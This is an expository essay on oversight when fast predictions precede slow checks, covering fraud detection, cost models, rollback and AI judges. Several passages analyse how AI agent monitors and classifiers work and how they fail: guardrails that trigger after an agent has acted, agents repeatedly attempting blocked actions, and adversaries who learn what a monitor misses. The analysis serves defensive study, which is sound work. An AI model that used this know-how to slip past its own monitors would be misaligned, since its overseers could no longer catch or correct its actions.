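# Fast Predictions and Slow Checks in Oversight

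## Fast predictions, slow checks and the time between them

Oversight means watching a process and stepping in when something goes wrong. This requires knowing which cases are bad, and that knowledge often comes first as a quick, unconfirmed judgment and later, after the damage is done, as a trustworthy answer. Banks, epidemiologists, statistical offices and companies that run AI systems all have this problem.

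When someone enters a card number on a website, the bank's software has about a hundred milliseconds to allow or refuse the payment, according to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2022). In that time, a statistical model can use the amount, the merchant and the country to score how likely fraud is, but the bank can't ask the cardholder. In the real system that Nguyen and colleagues measured, only 1% of defrauded cards were inactive an hour after their first fraud, and 30% after a day. Blocking most of them took a week to ten days, and some frauds were discovered only when cardholders reported them weeks later.

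The model's score is a *fast prediction*, a judgment that arrives in time to act on but before anyone knows whether it is correct. The confirmed fraud report is a *slow check*, a later and more trustworthy judgment. The answer it gives for that payment, "fraud" or "genuine", is the payment's *label*. *Verification latency* is the time between the decision and its slow check. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues treat this latency as a fixed number of days, after which all the labels for a given day's payments arrive together. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since real disputes arrive gradually.

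Each case has its own latency. The *blind period* is the stretch of recent time in which the bank has made decisions but their slow checks have not arrived. A bank that handles a million payments a day, with a latency of 30 days, always has about 30 million recent payments without labels. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the blind period a structural property of fields where checks arrive late. It usually lasts days or weeks for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for medical predictions. The blind period moves forward with the calendar for as long as the system runs.

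Some labels never arrive, a case that *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) classifies as "infinite" latency. Prati and de Faria (2026) point out in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that a label can be missing because the prediction itself prevented the check. For example, a lender that turns an applicant down will not find out whether she would have repaid.

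### Early, cheap and verifiable

An early signal can take a lot of work to produce, and a signal anyone can trust can arrive early.

The model's score comes early and takes so little effort to produce that every payment can have one, but nobody can verify it at that point. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes investigators who phone cardholders to ask whether they made a payment. The cardholder's answer is about the best evidence of fraud available, and it can come fairly soon, but calls take so much of the investigators' time that they can check only a few alerts a day.

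For job counts in the United States, the faster measure is the one that takes extra work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) compares a monthly survey of employers with the unemployment-insurance tax records that nearly all employers have to file anyway. The survey gives an early estimate, but someone has to run it every month, while the tax records are a by-product of collecting tax. The Economic Policy Institute's *Today's BLS preliminary benchmark revisions are necessary for timely and accurate data* (2025) describes the tax records as more accurate than the survey "but not as timely".

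The distinction matters because different causes of latency have different remedies. Nguyen and colleagues trace much of the delay in confirming card fraud to the limited number of investigators. Spending more on investigators would shorten that delay, and some newer systems shorten it by texting the cardholder about very high-risk payments. Neither remedy works for a five-year loan, because the default has not happened yet. A lender who wants to know sooner has to rely on a *surrogate*, which is an early measurement (such as a missed first instalment) used in place of a later outcome.

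### How often a monitor is wrong, and when that changes

Suppose a monitor scores 100,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that are harmful, is 0.1%. (Real rates can be lower. The European Central Bank put card fraud in the European Economic Area in 2024 at 0.033% of the value of card payments.) If the monitor catches 80 of the frauds and lets 20 through, its *miss rate*, the share of harmful cases that it lets through, is 20%. If it also flags 999 of the 99,900 genuine payments, its *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless cases that it flags or blocks, is 1%.

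At those rates, the monitor raises 1,079 alerts, of which only 80, about 7%, are frauds. When harm is rare, a small percentage of the harmless cases outnumbers a large percentage of the harmful ones. Investigators who can check a few alerts a day will spend most of their time on honest customers.

*Drift* is a change over time in the cases themselves, or in how their features relate to the truth. For example, thieves might switch from expensive electronics to small grocery purchases, which might raise the miss rate from 20% to 60%. Solozobov separates changes in the inputs from changes in what the same inputs mean. Only the first kind, such as a doubling of payments from abroad, is visible during the blind period, because detecting it doesn't require labels. If thieves learn to imitate ordinary shopping well enough, the payments look as they did last month, and only the slow checks can reveal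 the difference.

A change in the base rate is partly visible, but it can look like a decline in the monitor. If the number of frauds in the example falls from 100 to 50 and both error rates stay the same, the share of alerts that are real falls from 7% to about 4%. On a dashboard, the monitor seems to have deteriorated, though it hasn't changed. Prati and de Faria therefore recommend tracking performance on harmful and harmless cases separately, which means watching the miss rate and the false-alarm rate instead of a single overall figure.

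Drift also decides how much a given latency matters. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026), a paper on learning from streams in which one class is rare, divides the label delay by the length of the period over which an old pattern gives way to a new one:

ρ = label delay / length of the drift

At ρ = 0.25, the label arrives before a new pattern has replaced the one it describes. At ρ = 1, the labels reflect a mixture of old and new patterns. At ρ = 2, the pattern has gone before its label arrives, so even a correct label is out of date. A month's delay is harmless if fraud changes over years, but it makes labels useless for adapting to a scheme that lasts two weeks.

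### Slow checks can be wrong too

A slow check deserves more trust than a fast prediction, but not complete trust. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe how investigators never look at most payments, so banks label a payment genuine by default after enough days without a dispute.

That label is right only if cardholders notice fraud and report it. *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (Alashwali, Mysuru Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 150 American victims and found that half had discovered the fraud by reading their own statements, so the check depended on their habit of doing so. Most of the victims who made no report had no need to, because the bank had alerted them, but one had lost only a few dollars and another did not want to get a relative into trouble. The survey could recruit only people who knew about the fraud, so it cannot count those who never noticed.

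Company fraud stays hidden for longer. In the data behind *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025), only 30% of cases surfaced in the year they happened, and the researchers treat a "not fraud" label as reliable only after it has stood for eight years. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) uses the term "label maturity" for a related problem with online accounts, where the behaviour that reveals a fraudster can appear days or weeks after the account is opened. A fraudster who abandons an account early may never show that behaviour, so the account keeps its clean label. Verification latency is therefore partly a choice. An overseer who finalises labels after 30 days gets them sooner than one who waits for 90, but leaves more undiscovered fraud among the cases marked genuine.

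Official statistics have the same weakness. In September 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) estimated that the Bureau's survey had overstated March 2025 employment by 911,000 jobs. The final revision was 862,000, which is 49,000 smaller, according to Continuum Economics' *U.S. March 2026 Non-Farm Payroll Benchmark Revised Down by a Marginal 79k* (2026). For March 2026 the preliminary revision is only 79,000, and the Bureau describes it as a gap between two counts, "each subject to their own sources of error".

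### Four ways to arrange them

An overseer with a prediction now and a check later has four basic options.

One option is to act on the prediction alone. Card systems do this with blocking rules, which refuse a payment immediately. The Fraud Detection Handbook gives the example of a rule that denies any internet payment on an unsecured website. No investigator checks the payment before the rule refuses it, so a false alarm turns away an honest customer. The people who write these rules therefore try to keep them narrow, with very few false alarms.

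The opposite approach is to wait for the check every time. Claude Code, a programming tool in which an AI model edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, by default asks for approval before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that this means a developer cannot start a large task and walk away. Approval is also a slow check only to the extent that the developer reads what is on the screen.

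A third option is to hold only the cases that the prediction flags. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software tools) to pause ambiguous or high-risk actions in security work until a person approves them. If the review times out, the system should refuse the action. Anthropic's auto mode combines this option with acting on the prediction alone. A classifier model sorts each action as safe or risky before it runs and blocks the risky ones. The user sees a request for permission only if Claude keeps attempting actions that the classifier blocks. Until then, the classifier's verdict is final.

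The last option is to act now, check later and reverse the mistakes. Ordinary card payments depend on it. The bank approves a payment, and if the cardholder later reports fraud, the bank can refund the money. Of the 129 people in the survey by Alashwali and colleagues who reported a fraud, 109 got all their money back. But this works only for reversible harm, and nobody can recall a confidential file once a stranger has copied it.

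A *hybrid design* uses both fast predictions and slow checks to make decisions or estimates. Examples include holding flagged cases until they are checked, and acting on a prediction but reversing the action if a check contradicts it. The American job figures are also a hybrid, because the survey supplies the monthly number and the tax records later correct it. Most large systems combine several arrangements. Banks, for example, refuse some payments by rule, investigate others and refund a third group. The best arrangement depends on how much harm a miss, a false alarm and a delay each cause.

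People who build AI systems often classify monitoring instead by whether the review comes before or after the action. *Synchronous monitoring* finishes before an action takes effect, while *after-the-fact monitoring*, also called asynchronous, happens afterward. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes an after-the-fact system at AI companies in which monitoring models read transcripts of what the companies' own agents have done and pass suspicious activity to human reviewers.

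Monitoring is synchronous if the check finishes before the action happens, however long the check takes. A safety board that spends a month on a design before anyone builds it is monitoring synchronously, while a program that scans an email one second after it was sent is not. A check that runs at the same time as the action may or may not finish first. OpenAI lets developers start a guardrail, its name for an automatic check, alongside the agent to save time, but its documentation warns that the agent may already have used its tools when the guardrail triggers.

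Reviewing outputs after the fact can prevent later harm, though not the harm those outputs have already done. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person overrides a single output before it does damage, from systemic oversight, in which people often study combined data over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. A radiologist who corrects one patient's report is doing real-time oversight. An engineer doing systemic oversight might notice that the software has become worse at reading scans since the spring and retrain it to protect future patients.

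### What different kinds of evidence can show

Studies of how well these arrangements work differ widely in design. Statistical theory gives the error rates and losses under which waiting is better than acting. Finding out whether a particular bank or hospital meets those conditions requires data from that institution.

In a backtest, researchers give a forecasting method only the data that existed on each past date and compare its forecasts with the figures published later. This measures accuracy well if no revised data leak in, but it does not show that the forecasts would have improved anyone's decisions, because nobody acted on them. Fraud detection methods can be tested on past records in the same way, but those records may count fraudulent payments as legitimate if nobody disputed them.

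Randomised trials are the best way to find out whether a treatment that changes an early measure also changes the late outcome. Their results apply only to the treatments tested, and an early measure that predicted the late outcome for one drug can fail to predict it for another.

In controlled tests of AI monitors, experimenters plant the harmful actions, so they know every label from the start and can calculate the miss rate for attacks like the ones they planted. Records from deployed systems show real behaviour, and reviewers can count the false alarms among the cases they examine, but nobody knows how many harmful actions went unflagged. Training experiments, in which researchers reward a model for doing well on the fast signal, can show whether the signal stays accurate under that pressure, at least for the models and tasks they try.

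Studies of human reviewers measure what people do under time pressure, often on invented cases where a mistake has little consequence for them. Histories of actual failures cover cases with real stakes and can trace how a check failed. But people investigate disasters far more often than ordinary days, so readers cannot estimate from these histories how common such failures are.

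## When theory says to act on a prediction and when to wait

Which arrangement is cheapest depends on how common harm is, how often the monitor errs and what each kind of mistake costs. A small model combines these into an average cost per action. It needs eight numbers:

- *p*, the base rate
- *m*, the miss rate
- *f*, the false-alarm rate
- *H*, the harm from a harmful action that goes through
- *W*, the cost of blocking a harmless action
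- *D*, the cost of delaying an action until its slow check arrives
- *C*, the cost of the check itself
- *r*, the share of the harm that the overseer can still undo if the check comes after the action

The monitor flags a share s = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f of all actions. Assume for now that the slow check is always right and that stopping a harmful action in time prevents all its harm.

An overseer who acts on the prediction alone lets through the harmful actions that the monitor misses and blocks the harmless ones that it flags. An overseer who waits has to delay and check every action. Holding only the flagged actions limits the delays and checks to the share s of actions that are flagged, but the misses still get through. If the overseer also checks the unflagged actions later, each one requires a check, but this recovers the share r of the harm from the misses.

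In an invented example, the base rate is 0.001, the miss rate is 0.10 and the false-alarm rate is 0.05. The loss is 10 for a wrongful block, 5 for a delay and 0.2 for a check, and half of the harm is reversible.

| Arrangement | Average cost per action | H = 10,000 | H = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | pmH + (1 − p)fW | 1.50 | 10.50 |
| Wait for every check | D + C | 5.20 | 5.20 |
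| Hold flagged cases | pmH + s(D + C) | 1.26 | 10.26 |
| Hold flagged cases, check the rest later | pm(1 − r)H + sD + C | 0.95 | 5.45 |

At a harm of 10,000, misses add an average loss of 1.00 per action, much less than the loss from a delay, so waiting is the worst choice in the table. At 100,000, misses add 10.00 and waiting is best by a narrow margin. The last row shows why the monitor matters. Without it, an overseer who let every action through and checked it later would lose an average of p(1 − r)H + C per action, which is 5.20 at the lower harm and 50.20 at the higher.

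### Break-even points

Setting two of these costs equal shows where an overseer should switch.

Acting on the prediction alone and holding flagged cases both miss the same cases, so H cancels out. Holding has the lower expected loss when D + C, the combined loss from a delay and a check, is less than W multiplied by the share of alerts that are false. In the example, 98% of alerts are false, which puts the threshold at 9.82. D + C is 5.20, so holding is better.

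Checking the unflagged actions later adds (1 − s)C to the expected loss but removes pmrH, so it is worthwhile once H exceeds (1 − s)C / (pmr), or about 3,800. Delaying those actions until they are checked adds a further (1 − s)D but prevents the harm that a late check could not undo, so it is worthwhile once H exceeds (1 − s)D / (pm(1 − r)), or about 95,000. With these figures, the overseer should delay only the flagged actions when H is below 3,800, also check the unflagged actions later when H is between 3,800 and 95,000, and delay every action until it is checked when H is above 95,000.

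These points treat the monitor's error rates as fixed, but most monitors produce a score, and the error rates depend on the cutoff someone chooses. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that the best cutoff for a medical test depends on how likely the disease was before the test, and that treating the error rates as fixed leads doctors to test too little. The best cutoff also depends on the stakes. Suppose a lower cutoff reduces misses to 2% and raises false alarms to 20%. At a harm of 100,000, the expected loss from holding the flagged cases and checking the rest later is 2.20, less than half the loss from waiting. Waiting did better in the table only because the cutoff there suited smaller harms.

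### The same rule for a single case

Averages can hide large differences between cases, so let q be the probability that a particular action is harmful, given its score. Letting the action go ahead and checking later costs q(1 − r)H + C, holding it costs D + C, and refusing it costs (1 − q)W. When H is 10,000, the overseer should hold the action if q is between 0.1% and 48%, and refuse it if q is higher. In the example, q is about 0.01% for an unflagged action and about 1.8% for a flagged one, so the overseer should release unflagged actions and hold flagged ones.

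Medicine has had a rule of this form since Pauker and Kassirer published *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Under this rule, a doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, treat without testing if it is above a "test-treatment" threshold, and test only in between. Treating the patient is the precaution here, like blocking a payment.

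Tuberculosis is a good test of the rule because laboratory culture results often arrive after the doctor has had to decide. With no test available, the threshold probability of disease for treating is the harm of needless treatment divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating a sick patient. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) found that the calculated threshold is around 2–3%, while most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%.

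The doctors' estimates of the risks were close to those in the literature, so the gap arises when they weigh one risk against another. One explanation is that they mind a death caused by unnecessary treatment more than a death from untreated disease. An overseer who uses the cost model has to make the same judgment when choosing W and H, and can't calculate the answer. The doctors did respond to the stakes. De Rooij and colleagues review a study with invented patients in which the threshold for inpatients with HIV and possible tuberculosis was about 80% if the patient was stable and 3.4% if not.

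Outside the two thresholds, a test is not worth doing because no result would change the decision. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents that act on stored facts. In its example, an agent saved a shipping address sixty days ago. The agent can use the address unchecked to send printed documents but should confirm it before sending something valuable, even though the address is equally likely to be wrong in both cases.

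### Reversibility and rollback

In the example, waiting breaks even when the harm is about 47,000 / (1 − r), where r is the fraction of the harm that can be reversed. That is 47,000 if nothing is reversible, 95,000 if half is, and 475,000 if 90% is. If the overseer can undo everything without loss, the size of the harm doesn't matter, and delaying the unflagged actions is never worthwhile.

Databases come close to that ideal. When two programs change the same records at once, they can leave the data inconsistent. The usual protection is locking, in which one program makes the others wait. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, proposed letting every program go ahead and make its changes on private copies. When a program finishes, the system checks whether another program has changed anything the first one read while it was running. If nothing has changed,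 the copies replace the originals; otherwise, the system discards them and the program starts again.

The optimistic method works well when conflicts are rare. For insertions into a large index with 10,000 pages at its lowest level, Kung and Robinson calculated a probability below 0.0007 that one insertion would force another to restart. If validation takes almost no time, the optimistic method is then faster unless a restart takes more than about 1,400 times as long as locking. Where conflicts are frequent, programs keep repeating work, and some may never finish. Kung and Robinson proposed locking the whole database for a program that kept failing. They ended by asking for a method that would mix locking and restarting in "just the right amount", depending on how likely a conflict was.

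Rollback takes so little work here because nobody else sees the changes before validation. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) separates actions that a system can undo, such as ordinary database updates, from "real" actions that it cannot, such as those of cash dispensers and airplane wings. A system has to postpone a real action until the whole transaction is final. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray's examples were drilling a hole in metal, firing a missile and handing someone a dollar bill. Asking for the dollar back is a second action, which Gray calls compensation, and the other person may refuse.

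Even an ordinary update can become irreversible. If a second transaction reads it and becomes final, the system can no longer undo the update without contradicting that transaction. A slower check gives this more time to happen, so it tends to lower the reversible share r for actions that don't wait, as well as raising D for those that do.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds the distinction into a system for AI agents. The agent's file changes go into a shadow copy, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox until the system validates the whole task. In 45 risky workflows that the researchers constructed, an unprotected agent completed the harmful step every time, and Cordon stopped it every time. Rolling back took a median of about 4 milliseconds, but that speed doesn't protect the messages, which are safe only because they wait. Cordon is a hybrid that sorts actions by whether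 they are reversible rather than by how suspicious they look.

Compensation is harder outside a database. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives a sent email as an example of an action that no later step can reverse. It also notes that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. An overseer who assumes a high r for an AI agent should therefore be able to name the mechanism that provides it.

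### Where to spend scarce checks

There are usually too few people to do all the checks the formula requires, a limit the analysis has ignored so far. In the example, waiting for every check requires about twenty times as many checks before action as holding only the flagged cases. If the same people do all of them, a queue forms and D rises. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models such a queue for an agent that lacks information and can either keep searching or ask a busy person. If the person is free in one period out of ten, the agent waits ten periods on average, with a penalty for each. The best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed, and then ask.

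An overseer with a limited number of late checks should use them where q × r × H is largest, because that is the harm a check can still undo. An action that is probably harmful but wholly irreversible is worth checking only for what the overseer would learn from the label. Checks made before a decision are most useful near the cutoff, where the decision could go either way. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026) finds that, with the best possible risk estimates, each further check adds less benefit than the one before, which favours checking a targeted group over checking everyone. If the risk model is poor, the checks may go to the wrong group.

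A cheap screen over many cases can make a few careful checks go further, but only up to a point. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, considers an overseer who screens K cases and verifies B of them. A fraction p of the cases are worth verifying, and J is the number of bits of information that the screening score gives about whether a case is one of them. The share of verified cases that turn out to be worth the effort is at most

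p + √((ln 2 / 2) × JK / B)

In another invented example, p is 10%, J is 0.02 bits and the overseer can verify 100 cases. Choosing them at random yields 10 good ones. Screening 1,000 cases first yields at most 36, and screening 4,000 yields at most 63, so quadrupling the screening can at best double the gain over random choice. When harm is very rare, the bound hardly matters because there is little to find. Even if a perfect monitor had to flag 5% of actions at a base rate of 0.001, only 2% of its alerts would be correct.

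How much of that gain is achievable depends on the highest scores, since the overseer verifies only those cases. If the overseer screens 10,000 cases per verification instead of 100, the gain per verification grows by a factor of only about 1.4 when scores follow a bell curve. It can grow much more when extreme scores are more common, by a factor of about 3.2 for a Pareto distribution with exponent 4. Lei You's practical test is whether doubling the number of screened cases noticeably improves the best few, because if it doesn't, more screening will add little.

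Money may then be better spent on the checks. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares better prediction with greater screening capacity in social programmes and concludes that prediction is not always more important. Similarly, in the cost model with a harm of 10,000, halving the miss rate saves about 0.25 per action, the same as speeding up the late checks so that three-quarters of the harm is reversible instead of half.

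### When the assumptions fail

Suppose the slow check wrongly passes one harmful action in a hundred. Holding a flagged action for the check is then no longer safe, and once the harm H exceeds about 26,000, refusing the action without checking it has a lower expected loss. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that as the harm grows, the best choice can move from acting to checking, and then to declining without checking, because even a favourable result from an imperfect check eventually leaves too much risk. At a harm of 100,000, waiting for every check now has an expected loss of 6.20, compared with 5.54 for refusing the flagged actions and waiting for checks on the others.

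Wang and colleagues also tested the option to decline in a simulation that included unreliable checks and facts that no check could confirm. An agent that always acted caused harm in 67% of cases, and one that always verified first caused harm in 24%. With a gate that could decline, the agent caused no harm and used 38% fewer resources on checks than the agent that always verified. However, it acted in only 44% of cases, compared with 63% for the agent that always verified.

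That calculation assumes that the check's mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, but they are often related because a well-disguised fraud can fool both. Suppose the check catches every harmful action that the monitor flagged but only half of those that it missed. At a harm of 100,000, waiting for every check gives a loss of 10.20, slightly more than refusing every action. Holding the flagged cases and checking the rest later gives a loss of 7.95, so this hybrid is now better than waiting. Both losses are higher than before, but the loss from waiting rises more because its whole advantage was in catching what the monitor had missed. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) concludes that another AI verifier is useful only if it adds information that the others lack. An overseer who judges a second check by its overall accuracy can easily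 overestimate its value.

The harm may also have no known upper limit. If 99% of misses cause a harm of 10,000 and 1% cause a harm of 10 million, the average is about 110,000, which is enough to make waiting the best choice in the original example. But an overseer who had seen fifty misses would have a 60% chance of having seen none of the larger harms, and would then estimate H at 10,000. In some distributions the average is infinite, so every arrangement that lets any harm through has an infinite expected loss and the formulas cannot rank them. The overseer can instead limit what a single action can do, as a bank does with a payment limit, or set a maximum acceptable probability of serious harm. Wang and colleagues' gate limits both the probability of serious harm and the expected loss.

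An adversary changes the inputs on purpose. A thief who has learned what the monitor detects will send only payments that it misses, which pushes the miss rate towards 1. At a harm of 10,000, the four costs then become 10.50, 5.20, 10.26 and 5.45, the same as in the table for a harm ten times larger, so waiting again has the lowest cost. If the thief also chooses frauds that the bank cannot reverse, late checks recover nothing and the hybrid's cost rises to 10.45.

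One defence is to keep adjusting how much to check. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method that moves the threshold for review as results come in and keeps the share of errors that escape review below a chosen limit. The guarantee holds, apart from a small term that shrinks over time, even if an adversary picks the cases and the monitor's confidence scores are uninformative. But with uninformative scores, keeping the escaped share to 5% means auditing about 95% of decisions. The method also assumes that the auditor is always right.

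Unpredictable checks can deter as well as detect. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models applicants who learn how likely an audit is and then decide whether to lie about their assets. In the simplest case, where a lie gains G if it succeeds and brings a penalty F if an audit exposes it, an applicant can expect to lose by lying once the audit probability exceeds G / (G + F). With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 900, auditing slightly more than 10% of applications is enough. But this deterrent requires being able to penalize the person who lies, which is usually not possible with a thief using someone else's card.

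## How much a fast prediction can add to slow labels

The cost model needs a base rate, a miss rate and a false-alarm rate. An overseer can learn these only from labels, which are few and arrive late. Predictions are plentiful, because a model can score every case on the day it comes in. How much they add to the labels depends mainly on how closely they track the truth and whether that relationship stays the same.

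### Correcting the average prediction

Suppose an insurer wants to know what share of its claims are fraudulent. A model has scored 10,000 claims and flagged 12% of them. Investigators have also examined 200 other claims, picked at random, which the model had scored too:

| | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 16 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 170 |

The model flagged 26 of the 200 claims (13%), but only 20 of the 200 (10%) were fraudulent, so it overstated the fraud rate by 3 percentage points. Subtracting those 3 points from 12% gives an estimate of 9%.

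This is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements. With N unlabelled cases and n labelled ones, the estimate is

(average prediction over the N cases) − (average of prediction minus truth over the n cases)

The first part is precise but possibly biased, and the second part removes the bias. The method works for any model, even a bad one, as long as nobody trained the model on the labelled cases and those cases are a random sample of the same population. A bank whose investigators look only at alerts doesn't meet the second condition, so its labels show how often alerts are wrong but not how much fraud the model misses.

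If f is the prediction and Y the truth, the variance of the estimate is

Var(f) / N + Var(f − Y) / n

Since N is large, the second term dominates. The labels alone would give a variance of Var(Y) / n, so the predictions help when the model's errors vary less than the true values do. For the insurer, the errors have a variance of 0.069 and the true values have a variance of 0.090. The predictions shrink the 95% margin of error from 4.2 points to 3.7, about as much as 50 more labels would have.

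Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on datasets with known answers, hiding most of the labels and counting how many they needed to reach a given conclusion:

| Conclusion | Labels needed with predictions | Labels needed alone |
|---|---|---|
| Certain chemical changes are more common in disordered parts of proteins | 316 | 799 |
| More than 20% of galaxies are spiral | 189 | 449 |
| Median expression of a yeast gene exceeds a set level | 764 | 900 |
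| The Amazon lost forest between 2000 and 2015 | 21 | 35 |
| Private health insurance rises with income | 5,569 | 6,653 |
| Income rises with age by more than a set amount | 177 | 282 |

The savings range from 15% to 60%. In all six cases, treating the predictions as measurements gave an interval that did not contain the true value. Combining predictions with labels therefore did better in each case than using either alone.

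### What a correlation is worth

The correction can also make an estimate less precise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, simulated a quantity with a variance of 1 and made predictions by adding noise to it. When the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the errors have a variance of 4, so the corrected estimate has about four times the variance of an estimate from the labels alone, and an interval about twice as wide. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the predictions make almost no difference.

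Having too few unlabelled cases causes a similar problem. The Amazon dataset has only 1,596 plots of land, so when most of them were labelled, few were left for the predictions to cover. The labels alone then did better than the standard correction.

The remedy is to use the predictions only as much as they deserve. The weighted estimate is

(average of the n labels) + λ × (average prediction over the N cases − average prediction over the n cases)

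With λ = 0 this ignores the predictions, and with λ = 1 it is the original method. The variance is lowest at

λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f))

If predictions are unlimited, the original method does worse than the labels alone whenever this best λ is below one half. The insurer's best λ is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 9.4% with a margin of 3.1 points. Without predictions, the insurer would need about 350 labels instead of 200 to get the same margin.

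With the best weight and unlimited predictions, n labels give an estimate as precise as n / (1 − ρ²) labels would alone, where ρ is the correlation between prediction and truth. The predictions account for a share ρ² of the variance in the truth. Averaging them over unlimited cases removes the sampling error from that share, so only the remaining 1 − ρ² of the variance adds error to the estimate.

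| Correlation ρ | Each label counts as |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 |

Each label counts as ten only if the correlation ρ between the predictions and the labels reaches about 0.95. Scoring more cases doesn't help beyond a certain point, because it leaves ρ unchanged. Even if a mediocre monitor scores ten million transcripts, the auditors still have to resolve nearly all of the remaining uncertainty.

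In theory, the weighted estimate is never less precise than the labels alone, but this is guaranteed only for large samples. An overseer with a few dozen labels has to estimate λ from those same labels, and may get it wrong.

### When the judge is weaker than the model it judges

High correlations are hardest to get for new AI models, which are also the ones people most want to check quickly. Expert grading is slow and expensive, so developers often have one AI model (the judge) grade another's answers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many answers the judge grades. The theorem covers pass-or-fail grading of randomly chosen answers by a judge that agrees with the experts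 at least half the time.

To see why, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes in grading them. The most useful judge of this kind catches all 100 wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 100 right ones. Every answer it passes is right, but so are half of the 200 it rejects, and only the experts can tell which. In this case ρ² is 0.44, and each expert label counts as 1.8 labels. If the model and the judge both become more accurate, that figure gets closer to 2 but never passes it.

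A good model makes few mistakes, and the uncertainty about its score comes entirely from not knowing which answers are wrong. A judge that makes as many mistakes as the model can't identify those answers accurately enough to reduce the uncertainty much.

Real judges tend to be less useful than this best case, because models often fail on the same questions. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the better model gets everything right that the judge does. Whenever the model is wrong, the judge is wrong in the same way and marks the answer correct. Dorner and colleagues show that each expert label then counts as at most 1.125 labels. Without any expert labels, such a judge would rank a group of better models in reverse order, because it disagrees more often with the more accurate ones.

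How often a judge agrees with experts is a poor guide to how many labels it can save, though developers often defend judges this way. In this example, a judge that rejected 10% of the answers at random would agree with the experts on 82% of them and get the model's average score right. But its correlation with the truth would be zero, so it would save no labels.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the savings in labels, using models released in 2024 or earlier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a judge's predictions made each label worth less than two, and often much less, except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot responses, GPT-4's predictions made each label worth close to two for some models, but always less than two. Dorner and colleagues also review earlier studies of corrected AI judges,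 in which the gain was rarely more than 50%. The models they tested are out of date, but the theorem applies to any judge and any model.

Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict raised the savings somewhat, but not above a factor of two when the judge was the weaker model. Splitting the test by subject also made little difference. Even when the stronger Claude judged GPT-4, each label counted as more than two labels in only 6 of 57 subjects.

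The limit is higher if judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can make each label count as up to four, and one that makes a tenth as many can make it count as up to twenty. So the theorem is a problem for using an old model to grade a better one on the same kind of problem, but much less of one for tasks where mistakes are easy to spot.

The theorem also covers only unbiased methods. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a little bias in exchange for less variance. They estimate the model's failure rate together with the judge's error rates, and keep those error rates within a range that the labelled cases make plausible. If a judge has caught 16 of 20 known failures, for example, their default range for its miss rate is roughly 13% to 33%. The method lowered the mean squared error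 by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when they made separate estimates for cases where the judge was more and less confident. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. A 30% reduction is useful, roughly what 40% more labels would give, but experts are still needed.

### Learning while the outcomes are late

An insurer estimating a fraud rate can wait for the labels before it publishes a figure, but a lender has to keep making loans in the meantime. Suppose the lender can offer each customer one of four repayment plans. It learns how a loan turned out only after 100 more customers have arrived, but it learns quickly whether the first instalment was on time, late or missed. The lender must decide whether to use that early signal to choose the next plan or wait for the outcome.

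Theorists call this a *bandit* problem, after the slot machine, because the learner sees the result only of the option it chose. They measure performance by *regret*, the learner's total loss minus the loss from always using the single best option. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, worked out how small a regret a learner can guarantee when it sees a signal at once and the loss later. If the relation between signal and loss can change adversarially, regret grows as

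√((K + d)T)

If each signal has a fixed average loss, regret grows as

√((K + min{S, d})T)

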